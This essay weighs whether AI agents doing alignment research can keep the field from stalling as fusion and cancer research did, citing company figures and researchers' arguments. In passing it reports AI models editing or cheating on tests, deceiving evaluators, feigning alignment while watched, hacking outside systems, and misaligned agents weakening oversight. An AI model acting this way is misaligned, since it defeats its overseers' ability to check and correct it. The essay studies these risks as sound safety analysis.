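# Will AI-Automated Research Keep Alignment from Stalling as Fusion and Cancer Research Did?

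## What a stalled field is, and how much research AI now does

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems, including ones more capable than people, to pursue what their developers and users intend. A coding assistant that edits the tests until its broken program passes them is a small, familiar alignment failure. Researchers worry about larger failures in systems that people can no longer supervise closely, and nobody has yet shown how to rule those out.

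Fusion and cancer research are the usual cautionary examples of a stalled field. Governments have paid for fusion research since the 1950s, and no power station yet runs on it. The United States began its "war on cancer" in 1971, and cancer remains one of the most common causes of death. Money, staff and papers grew for decades in both fields. Alignment may soon receive far more hours of skilled work than either ever did, because the companies that build AI systems have begun to hand research to the systems themselves. If the older fields were short of researchers, that extra work is a reason to expect alignment to do better, but if they lacked something else, ten times the staff would have left them roughly where they were.

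### Terms

A base rate is how often, or how fast, an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If 10 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials reach the market, the base rate of success is 10 per cent. A field is stalled if its funding, staff and number of papers grow for decades while its stated central problem stays unsolved. Fusion research meets this definition if its central problem is building a power station that covers its costs.

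Research labour means the hours of skilled work, such as debugging, that people or AI agents put into research. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. The binding constraint is the input that currently limits progress, so that adding more of any other input changes little. When Claude began producing code in bulk at Anthropic, the company that makes it, the binding constraint became the time people needed to review that code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

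A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one cares about, such as a benchmark score for honesty. Code output is one such proxy for research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic conceded that public benchmarks have a similar limit. They show outsiders a lot about what a model can do, but cannot show how much it speeds up the making of the next one.

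A crisp task, such as writing a formal proof that a computer can check line by line, has clear criteria for success that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as choosing which of two safety projects deserves the next year of work, has no such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE to test judgement on fuzzy tasks in AI safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that with a shortcut removed from the test, scores decline over time, most of all for OpenAI's models, until they fall below chance. A model that guessed would score at chance, so a lower score suggests a consistent preference for answers the key marks wrong. One possible explanation, he wrote, is that the answers are matters of opinion. The scores alone can't show whether the models' answers or the key's are better.

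### Three meanings of "stalled"

People who call a field stalled may mean that it has made no progress, that its progress is slow and steady, or that it advances on everything except its stated goal. They often switch between these meanings, and a forecast for alignment depends a good deal on which one they mean.

If alignment research made no progress at all, researchers in 2036 would know as little about controlling a very capable system as they do today. Few well-funded fields produce so little, and alignment would have to be unusually unlucky to be one of them.

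Slow, steady progress is a more serious prospect. Developers might make deception or sabotage a little rarer with each generation of models while the models' capabilities grow faster. In medicine, people die because progress is slow, but a treatment that arrives thirty years late still works for everyone who falls ill afterwards. Alignment methods may have to arrive before the systems that need them, so a rate of improvement that would be impressive in cancer research could be too slow for alignment. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has said publicly that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

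A field can also stall while advancing on everything except its goal. Scores on honesty benchmarks rise, papers multiply, and tools for inspecting a model's internals improve, but nobody can tell whether a system more capable than its examiners is doing what they want. People in such a field have trouble noticing the stall because every proxy they track is improving. Cheap AI labour might even make the stall worse. If agents are best at work with a measurable result, a laboratory that adds thousands of them will get much more of whatever it can measure, while the gap between the proxy and the goal stays as wide as before.

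### Why famous failures make a poor base rate

Fusion and cancer research come up in arguments about alignment because they stalled, or seem to have. Examples chosen this way can't give a base rate for stalling, because they leave out every field that received money and staff and then solved its problem.

Even a complete list of today's open problems would make slow problems look more common than they are. Suppose that researchers take up ten new problems a year, solve nine of them in five years each, and need a century for the tenth. After a century, 45 quick problems (nine a year for five years) and 100 slow ones are open at any moment. Slow problems make up 69 per cent of the open list, although only 10 per cent of all problems are slow. People also tend to forget solved problems. Few think of smallpox as a research field that succeeded, because the field closed once it had.

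But by the same arithmetic, a problem that has outlasted the quick ones is probably slow to solve, and alignment researchers have worked on theirs for well over a decade. Very few people worked on it for most of that time, though, so the number of years may overstate the effort it has received. Optimists also select their cases, citing chess, Go and protein structure as precedents because AI succeeded there. A fair estimate of how often fields stall needs a set of fields chosen before anyone looked at how they turned out, though the famous failures are still useful for showing how a field can stall.

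Any set of historical cases, fair or not, has a further problem. People did the research in nearly all of them, and researchers take years to train, so no earlier field could multiply its labour several times over within months.

### How much research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of Claude's role in its AI research and development. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls work that Claude "leads", the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude led about 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or "collaborated" on more than 90 per cent, and did none of the work fully on its own.

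The method affects how far these numbers can be relied on. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level, so Claude was assessing its own contribution. The index also counts only work above a threshold, so it can rise sharply if many tasks start just below it. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months therefore does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

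In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can finish clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday; before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, a distinction eWeek drew in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. People still set the priorities. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

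OpenAI's success rates also overrepresent crisp tasks. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded, and looked only at tasks for which it could find a true outcome. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, as the outcomes of fuzzy tasks tend to be.

A sequel to that report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gave newer figures on 18 November. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. Success varied widely by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring a training run but 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research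 infrastructure. If agents simply did well on tasks with clear criteria for success and badly on those without, one would expect coding to score higher than communication, since code either runs or fails while a research summary can be good or bad in many ways. Communication may be easier for agents, and a mediocre summary may also be easier to pass off as a success than a broken program.

The volume of agent work grew faster than its reliability. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, agents were running for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. At that rate, agents would work about 2,080 eight-hour days per researcher over a year, roughly nine times what one person works. An hour of agent work is less useful than an hour of a good researcher's,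 and nobody has a settled way to convert between them.

In a survey in the same report, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. The higher figure for headcount is weak evidence that labour was already less scarce than computing power. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are only a rough indication of how much staff value the agents.

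There are fewer figures for alignment in particular, because both companies' headline figures cover AI research and development as a whole. OpenAI staff who work on safety, and on the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, said that people came up with all the main ideas they named in the company's two latest flagship models, and that agents helped to carry them out. Colleagues who work on the initial stage of training described developing some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77 per cent between January and September, more in absolute terms than any other category of research, but TechRadar reports that the company attributed this to recruitment and to existing staff who changed their focus.

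All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and both companies sell the agents in question. OpenAI warned that part of its improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. Individual impressions are weaker evidence still. When METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had raised the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup. METR thought this might be because they had in mind earlier findings of a gap between perceived and actual gains.

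METR provided an outside check by examining Anthropic's internal data from August to October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier pace. METR also cautioned, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic had the right to redact the public version and removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat carried in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section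 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but, unlike the company, thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The opposed views

Optimists about automation expect AI agents to supply enough skilled work, cheaply enough, to keep alignment from stalling as other fields did. Their opponents answer that alignment is limited by the difficulty of checking results, by unclear concepts or by experiments that nobody can run, rather than by a shortage of researcher hours. Others accept only part of that objection. They expect AI labour to greatly speed up the crisp tasks, after which the fuzzy ones will limit the rate of progress.

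## The view that AI researchers will break the pattern

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued since 2022 that people could build an AI system that does alignment research as well as they do and run many copies of it, rather than solve alignment by themselves. He first tried to carry out this plan at OpenAI.

### The plan at OpenAI

Leike argued in March 2022 that talent was the binding constraint on alignment research, because there were more promising projects than people to pursue them. Automation, he wrote, would let a company make alignment progress by spending money on computing power. He also thought it easier to judge an idea than to have one, so a model could produce a hundred ideas, or a million, and people would only have to pick out the best. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raised the concern that research assistants good enough to help with alignment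 would also make AI more capable before anyone had solved it. Leike had partly conceded this in his proposal, because most of the hours in experimental alignment research go to the same engineering as other AI research.

OpenAI adopted the plan that August. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues wrote that the system would need to match people only in the fields relevant to the work, and that such a "narrower" system should be easier to align than a general one. They also warned that the plan could fail because the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first.

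In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for working out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company launched a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale it up. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that agents would have to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks to raise research output by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000.

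OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, in May 2024, within days of the departures of Sutskever and Leike. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. His half-dozen sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. A year earlier, Leike had told Rob Wiblin in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that with a good plan he could make a strong case for much more than the promised amount.

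The episode is relevant to how much AI labour alignment will get, because that labour runs on computing power and a company's leaders decide who gets it. It doesn't show whether automated researchers work, since no model of that time could do the research.

### Leike's argument in 2026

In January 2026 Leike, at Anthropic, returned to the argument in *Alignment is not solved*. He began with evidence that alignment improves with effort. Early in 2025, models trained heavily by trial and error looked worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived its evaluators. To measure such behaviour, Anthropic has an AI agent put a model into a tempting scenario, such as one in which it faces shutdown unless it harms people, and a separate model judges what it does. On this measure Claude improved markedly between May and November 2025. A modest amount of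 extra training material reduced one family of failures, which Leike calls agentic misalignment, to essentially zero.

Other researchers went further than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. His lower estimate holds even if there is no more progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He thinks alignment is easier than people feared because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure.

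Leike called the audit scores the best available measure but a very imperfect one. They are a proxy, and they cover only the scenarios that the auditing agents construct. Six months after his essay, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Evidently, developers can train away the failures they find and still face serious ones that they had not detected.

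Leike mainly argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly, which might be extremely difficult. He thinks they need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They can supervise this model because they can understand work in their own field. If people could work out how to align superintelligence, a model with human-level research ability could too.

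Researchers who can understand the work may still not have time to read it. In 2023 Leike told Filan that if a system did the work of millions of people, nobody could look at all of it, and reviewers would miss important bugs. At the rate OpenAI's agents had reached by October 2026, a researcher checking everything would have to review nearly six days of work every day. People would therefore have to sample the work or let other AI systems do most of the reading.

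Leike also argued that progress is already measurable in several areas of alignment, which gives agents a target to optimise. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one, and researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model would get 90 per cent after training on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 81 per cent has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 0.7 of the gap. Researchers can use the same score for scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge difficult work, and for ways of drawing out what a model knows without human labels. Audits measure the alignment of released models, and simulated attacks measure how well safeguards contain a model that misbehaves. For areas without such measures, Leike suggested that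 researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and revise it until it became hard to cheat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, have since used agents to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure.

Leike did not think that models had good research taste, the judgement of which questions and results are worth pursuing. He proposed to compensate by having agents try many things, including some that a person with better taste would skip, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times.

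Replication will catch results that arose by chance, but not errors that every copy of a model makes. Suppose agents produce 10,000 results, of which 100 are valuable, and a check passes 90 per cent of the valuable ones and 5 per cent of the rest. People are then left with 585 results, of which 90 are valuable. A second check with independent errors would leave about 106, of which 81 are valuable. If the second checker makes the same errors as the first, all 585 remain. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Leike's essay. He wrote that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose that protection.

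The last step in the argument is Leike's claim that, even if nobody can automate taste, decisions that depend on it take up only a very small part of alignment researchers' time now. Automating the engineering would still let them get much more done. But that share is small partly because the engineering has been slow. A researcher who waits a week for an experiment chooses the next one once a week. With a hundred agents, the same researcher would have to choose far more often and interpret a hundred sets of results. Leike (2026) himself wrote in an April post on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate.

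### Amodei's version for all of science

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar forecast for science in general in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guessed that it would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

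Amodei claimed that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which he took as a sign that skill limits their number more than luck or slow experiments do. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei concluded that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. The evidence fits other explanations too. A scientist who has made one famous discovery gets more money and better students for the next, and almost any discovery looks in hindsight as if it could have come sooner.

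Amodei doubted that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because intelligence runs into limits of other kinds. He listed five:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
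- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and ethics slow things down, as with clinical trials.
- Physical laws set hard limits.

He expected AI to find ways around some of these over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with work on cells.

Amodei uses cancer as one of his examples. He noted that death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for several decades, and suggested that cuts of 95 per cent or more in both deaths and new cases seem possible. By his figures, cancer research has been slow but has not stalled. At that rate, deaths would fall by 87 per cent in a century, and a 95 per cent cut would take about 148 years. His forecast for cancer therefore requires more than the 50 to 100 years of progress that he expects AI to compress.

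Amodei did not apply the list to alignment. An optimist could say that much of it does not apply, since alignment experiments run on computers and need no patients or animals. The item that best fits alignment is probably the shortage of data. Researchers cannot yet observe a system far more capable than people, just as physicists cannot observe what a bigger accelerator would show.

### What sets AI labour apart from hired labour

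Earlier fields may have had trouble turning money into good researchers, but optimists can point to several ways AI labour differs. A company that has trained one model can run as many copies as its chips allow, all equally able, whereas a laboratory's thousandth hire may well be less able than its first. Copies work in parallel, day and night. Amodei estimates that a model reads a page in a couple of seconds and writes one in about twenty, so one copy's findings can reach all the others almost at once. Each new model also upgrades the entire workforce, whereas a laboratory has to train every recruit.

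Optimists think this speed matters most if there is a lot of urgent work to do. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay that builds on Leike's proposal, argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work at short notice, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. Leike told Filan that getting more AI researchers only means buying more chips.

The low hourly cost of AI researchers is less certain to last. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, has argued that computing power may become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years as demand for AI grows. According to a summary in the newsletter of Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, Patel expects the rise to be temporary because robots will eventually make chips cheaply. If prices do rise, alignment teams will have to bid against other users of AI for computing power until prices fall.

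In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their headcount to keep their AI tools. If output rises in proportion to headcount, a manager who would give up at most a quarter of the team thinks that three people with the tools match four without them. The poll therefore implies a gain per person of about 11 to 33 per cent. A year later, OpenAI's research staff were willing to give up 40 per cent, which implies a gain of about two-thirds. These are opinions, collected at two companies with different questions, but the gains they imply are far below the tenfold gain at the bottom of Leike's range.

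### Whether AI would solve it in time

Leike calls today's work alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they cannot, he wrote, many current methods will no longer work as they do now, and nobody has solved that problem. He also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, and warned that faster AI research might leave little time. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer much the same about superhuman systems. CBS News reported that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki,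 OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that month that no laboratory had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

None of them claims that the problem is insoluble. Leike infers that a human-level AI can solve it because people could. This follows if the AI matches people at every part of the work, including judgement, and honestly tries. Even then, the AI might not solve the problem in time, because people might take fifty years.

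Suppose solving alignment would take 500 people 20 years, or 10,000 researcher-years. Leike told Filan that he hoped for agents that could do thousands of years of work every week, which would complete that much work in a month or so. But if the work includes 40 experiments that each depend on the one before, and each takes three weeks of training and testing, the experiments will take 120 weeks however many agents there are. Parallel labour helps most with problems that researchers can work on in many ways at once, and nobody knows how much of alignment is like that.

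Leike allowed in 2022 that a solution may also lie beyond human ability. In that case, he would have each generation of AI researchers align a slightly better one, until some generation can do what people cannot. But mistakes could accumulate. If each handover succeeds 95 per cent of the time and nobody catches the failures, the chance that all ten of ten handovers succeed is about 60 per cent. Better checks at each stage would improve those odds, but they have to work on systems that might try to deceive the people running them. Leike told Wiblin that a model that wants to help and a model that only pretends to look exactly the same while people are watching. He proposed keeping some tests entirely out of training so that a model could not learn to pass them.

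The same agents would also speed up the rest of AI research. Leike told Filan that alignment would gain more because its community is smaller. That is true if both fields receive the same amount of AI labour. If 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on making AI more capable, adding 10,000 agents to each field would make them almost equal in size. If agents instead make every researcher ten times as productive, the ratio stays at ten to one. The outcome depends on how companies divide their computing power, and the Superalignment team's experience is a discouraging precedent.

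## The view that researcher hours are not the limit

Giving alignment a larger share of computing power would help only if more research hours would speed it up. Some alignment researchers doubt they would, and a few think a large increase in research could leave the field worse off.

The alignment field is small enough that a large influx of AI agents could transform it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, and about 600 in 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If 2 per cent of those agents moved to alignment, they would match the 2025 field in number, though perhaps not in skill.

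### Why a flood of work might hurt

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that he would rather alignment had no money than public money. When asked what could go wrong with $100 billion a year, he cited the war on cancer. He said politicians had put money into one disease without knowing which projects deserved it. He guessed that cutting cancer funding tenfold might do patients little harm, because researchers would test fewer weak treatments in clinical trials and still produce about as many good ones.

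That guess is right only if the gap in quality is very large. Suppose researchers run 1,000 cancer trials and 3 per cent succeed, which gives 30 useful treatments. If they ran only 100 trials, 30 would have to succeed to give patients as many treatments. Doubling the success rate to 6 per cent would give them six.

Wentworth worried more about standards. He thinks the median researcher has much more influence than the best researchers over which ideas spread through a field. In psychology, he said, the best people knew enough statistics to recognise a bad study, but the median psychologist did not, at least until about a decade earlier, so studies that nobody could replicate became famous. He expected $100 billion to attract so many people with nominal alignment projects that they would soon make up more than 90 per cent of the field. Politicians who didn't understand the subject would ask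 experts whom to fund, and most of those experts would be newcomers.

Cancer research has made steady progress despite all this, and Wentworth credits clinical trials. A trial shows whether a treatment works, whatever the median researcher thinks of it. Alignment researchers have no comparable signal, so he expected a large influx of money to do more damage in alignment. He was fairly confident that the money would do at most a tenth as much good as the amount suggested, but much less sure that it would do net harm, unless it also made AI more capable.

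Weak researchers lower a field's standards by becoming its readers, reviewers and teachers, and agents could fill those roles very quickly. If 600 people worked alongside 6,000 copies of one model, the median researcher would be a copy of that model, and its judgement would set the standard. This could be better than hiring 6,000 people, because a company can improve every copy at once by retraining the model, and agents have no reputations to defend. But if the company rewards the model for reports that today's median researcher would approve, the agents will learn today's standards and apply them to far more work.

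A large volume of papers also makes good ones harder to find, even if standards hold. A researcher who needs an hour to judge each paper finds a good one every ten hours on average if a tenth of papers are good. If one in a thousand is good, it takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Agents could do the searching if they can recognise good alignment research, but Leike doubted that models had that taste.

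### Fast feedback and slow feedback

Against Wentworth, one critic pointed out that machine learning, the field behind today's AI, is huge, receives a lot of public money and still makes good progress. The critic suggested that this is because experiments quickly show whether a method works and because leading conferences reject most submissions (NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepts about a quarter). If so, experimental alignment research should also keep making progress after an influx of money, and only theoretical work would be at risk.

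Wentworth replied that the dangerous problems are the ones without good feedback. If developers can see a failure coming, they will probably stop it without a special research effort, so the failures that could kill people are the ones nobody sees in time.

This reply has a gap, since a failure can surprise its developers and still leave them time to learn from it. The hacks that AI companies acknowledged in the summer of 2026 were failures of this kind. Wentworth also needs the claim that for some failures the first clear sign comes too late, as it would with a system that behaves well until people can no longer correct it.

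AI labour would speed up work on such failures as it speeds up machine learning only if someone could reproduce them on a small and harmless scale. This has become easier for some failures. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, observed in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that researchers can now test ideas about deceptive AI that they could once only discuss, because models have become capable enough to show the behaviour. But a small version may not behave like the large one, and some versions would be unsafe to build at all.

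Another critic of Wentworth's pointed to France, where the state pays for many permanent research posts and mathematicians have won a large share of the Fields Medals. On this view, more secure jobs lead to more good research, and who pays matters little. The comparison is weak because a mathematician can check a proof line by line and confirm that it is valid, while an alignment paper may contain valid mathematics about a system unlike any that companies will build. If agents wrote thousands of correct proofs about alignment, people would still have to decide which ones describe real systems.

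### Choosing problems because they are easy

Wentworth went further in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay that takes its central image from an old joke. A drunk man loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do the same.

He explained this by selection. Two graduates join the field. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows even when it could fool the tools people use to check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she has made no headway, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on an easier problem and gets some small results. He feels he is making progress, funders can see his output, and he stays. Over the years the field fills up with people like Bob, although nobody has decided that his problem matters more.

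Wentworth also described people who glimpse the hard problem, see no place to start and turn back within seconds, then find a reason why the easier problem was worth doing. He thinks companies select safety ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI, and who also needs a safety strategy, will tend to adopt the ideas of safety thinkers whose views leave room for racing.

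The essay offers a theory of how the field could have gone wrong but doesn't show that it has. Wentworth says he is taking the diagnosis for granted, and he allows that under this mechanism the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Still, the pattern he describes is common enough in research that it would be surprising if alignment had escaped it entirely.

Unlike Alice, agents don't need a grant, a career or encouragement, so a company could keep a thousand of them on her problem for a year. But developers train agents largely by rewarding results they can check, which is the same pressure that kept Bob in the field, applied many thousands of times. An agent trained this way might produce small, tangible results on any problem, including Alice's, and leave the hard part alone. Wentworth's charge would apply to AI labour too unless someone rewarded agents for honestly reporting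 that they had made no progress.

Wentworth's own remedy implies that AI could help more than his pessimism suggests. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see where to start on the hard problems. By that reasoning, a model with the same ability would help a great deal. He objects to the belief that enough hours of weaker work could substitute for that ability.

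### Researchers who do not stack

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment, has claimed that alignment researchers "don't stack", meaning that several good ones get little more done together than they would working separately. One would expect this in a field that hasn't agreed on what its problem is, because each researcher has their own approach, which others can't easily take over.

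Even if Soares is right, extra researchers are worth having. If each line of attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, twenty researchers on twenty different lines have a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. This holds even though the extra researchers don't speed up each other's work.

Copies of one model share their findings quickly, and their work would probably add up better than people's, but they might all choose the same approach. Twenty copies that do so have about a 5 per cent chance of success, though perhaps they get their answer sooner. AI labour would therefore have to try really different approaches, which companies could encourage by using different models or deliberately assigning agents to unpopular approaches. Nobody knows how much variety that would produce.

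### Institutions as the limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the main obstacles to progress on alignment are structural barriers outside research. It disputes what it calls the "big" version of the plan to automate alignment, which assumes that alignment research is short of capable minds, so better AI models will speed it up at the same rate as they increase the risk. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* responds that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

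Smarter agents would not have gotten OpenAI's Superalignment team the computing power it was promised, or stopped Anthropic from redacting METR's assessment. If institutions are the limit, a critical period of 6 to 12 months is a poor time to start building them. Before the agents arrive in large numbers, companies would need rules about who allocates computing power, who sees the evidence and who can stop a release.

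The argument holds for AI labour only if people still make the decisions that agents wait for, as they do at present. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies have handed over to AI less of the decision-making, such as whether to release a model, than of any other part of AI research. They also quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. That figure might include sessions that someone left open, but it suggests that many agents already have more time than they can use.

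Companies could shorten this institutional delay by letting AI agents make the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards this, and they regard it as a danger because nobody can yet guarantee that the agents are aligned. A misaligned agent with authority over research could approve safety experiments that waste time, or weaken the oversight of other agents.

### Which work is short of hours

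Many people who accept part of this case still think alignment needs more labour. Whether it does depends largely on the kind of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work.

Empirical research means designing and running experiments toward a goal that has already been set, such as finding which training method most reduces deception on an existing test. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI agents are well on the way to doing this work because it takes nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable. He excludes test design from this category, although the same people often do both and test design is often the harder part.

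Conceptual research covers what alignment should mean and how to measure it, including the design of tests. Cotton-Barratt expects this to be harder to automate, because no signal reliably shows when someone has made progress. Direct alignment work is the engineering done to make a particular system as aligned as possible, for example by checking its training tasks or watching it for bad behaviour during training.

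Direct work looks clearly limited by researcher hours. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, and that people read about 50. Reading them all would take 2,000 times as much reviewing. AI reviewers can supply those hours, but it is unclear whether they would notice what a careful person would.

There is also some evidence that hours limit empirical work. Chen and colleagues wrote that progress on measurable failures still depends on researchers' time, because someone has to propose a fix, run the experiment and check that the fix works in new situations without making the model worse at other things. They gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, which reduced ten such failures. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best of the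 agents' methods beat the researchers' methods, and starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), lists several limits. Researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources. Chen and colleagues checked for damage to the models' abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so the fixes may have harmed other abilities. They did not test whether the improvements would survive heavy further training on other tasks. They also caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. Someone must also adapt the benchmarks for each stronger model, because the old questions become too easy. The agents removed a shortage of researcher hours, but only on a task that people had already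 defined.

Cotton-Barratt concludes from such cases that if agents will soon run alignment experiments in bulk, the most useful thing people can do beforehand is to specify better targets for them. He also warns that companies might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. Agents that maximized the best available score could then produce a worse system than a training process that experts chose using their best judgement.

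### Three ways to tell good research from bad

Carlsmith classifies research by how people judge it. For some tasks, they can check whether a number has improved. AI developers have made much of their progress this way, for instance by making a model better at predicting the next word of a text, and alignment researchers can do the same by reducing how often a model flatters its users.

Research in what Carlsmith calls normal science can't be judged by a single score. Biologists disagree about whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next, but further experiments settle many of these disputes, and in some sciences mathematics settles others. Carlsmith considers the human record in this kind of science fairly strong, and he puts a lot of alignment research in this group. In one study he cites, a model trained on insecure computer code became misaligned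 in other ways as well. Alignment researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can inspect and alter every part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

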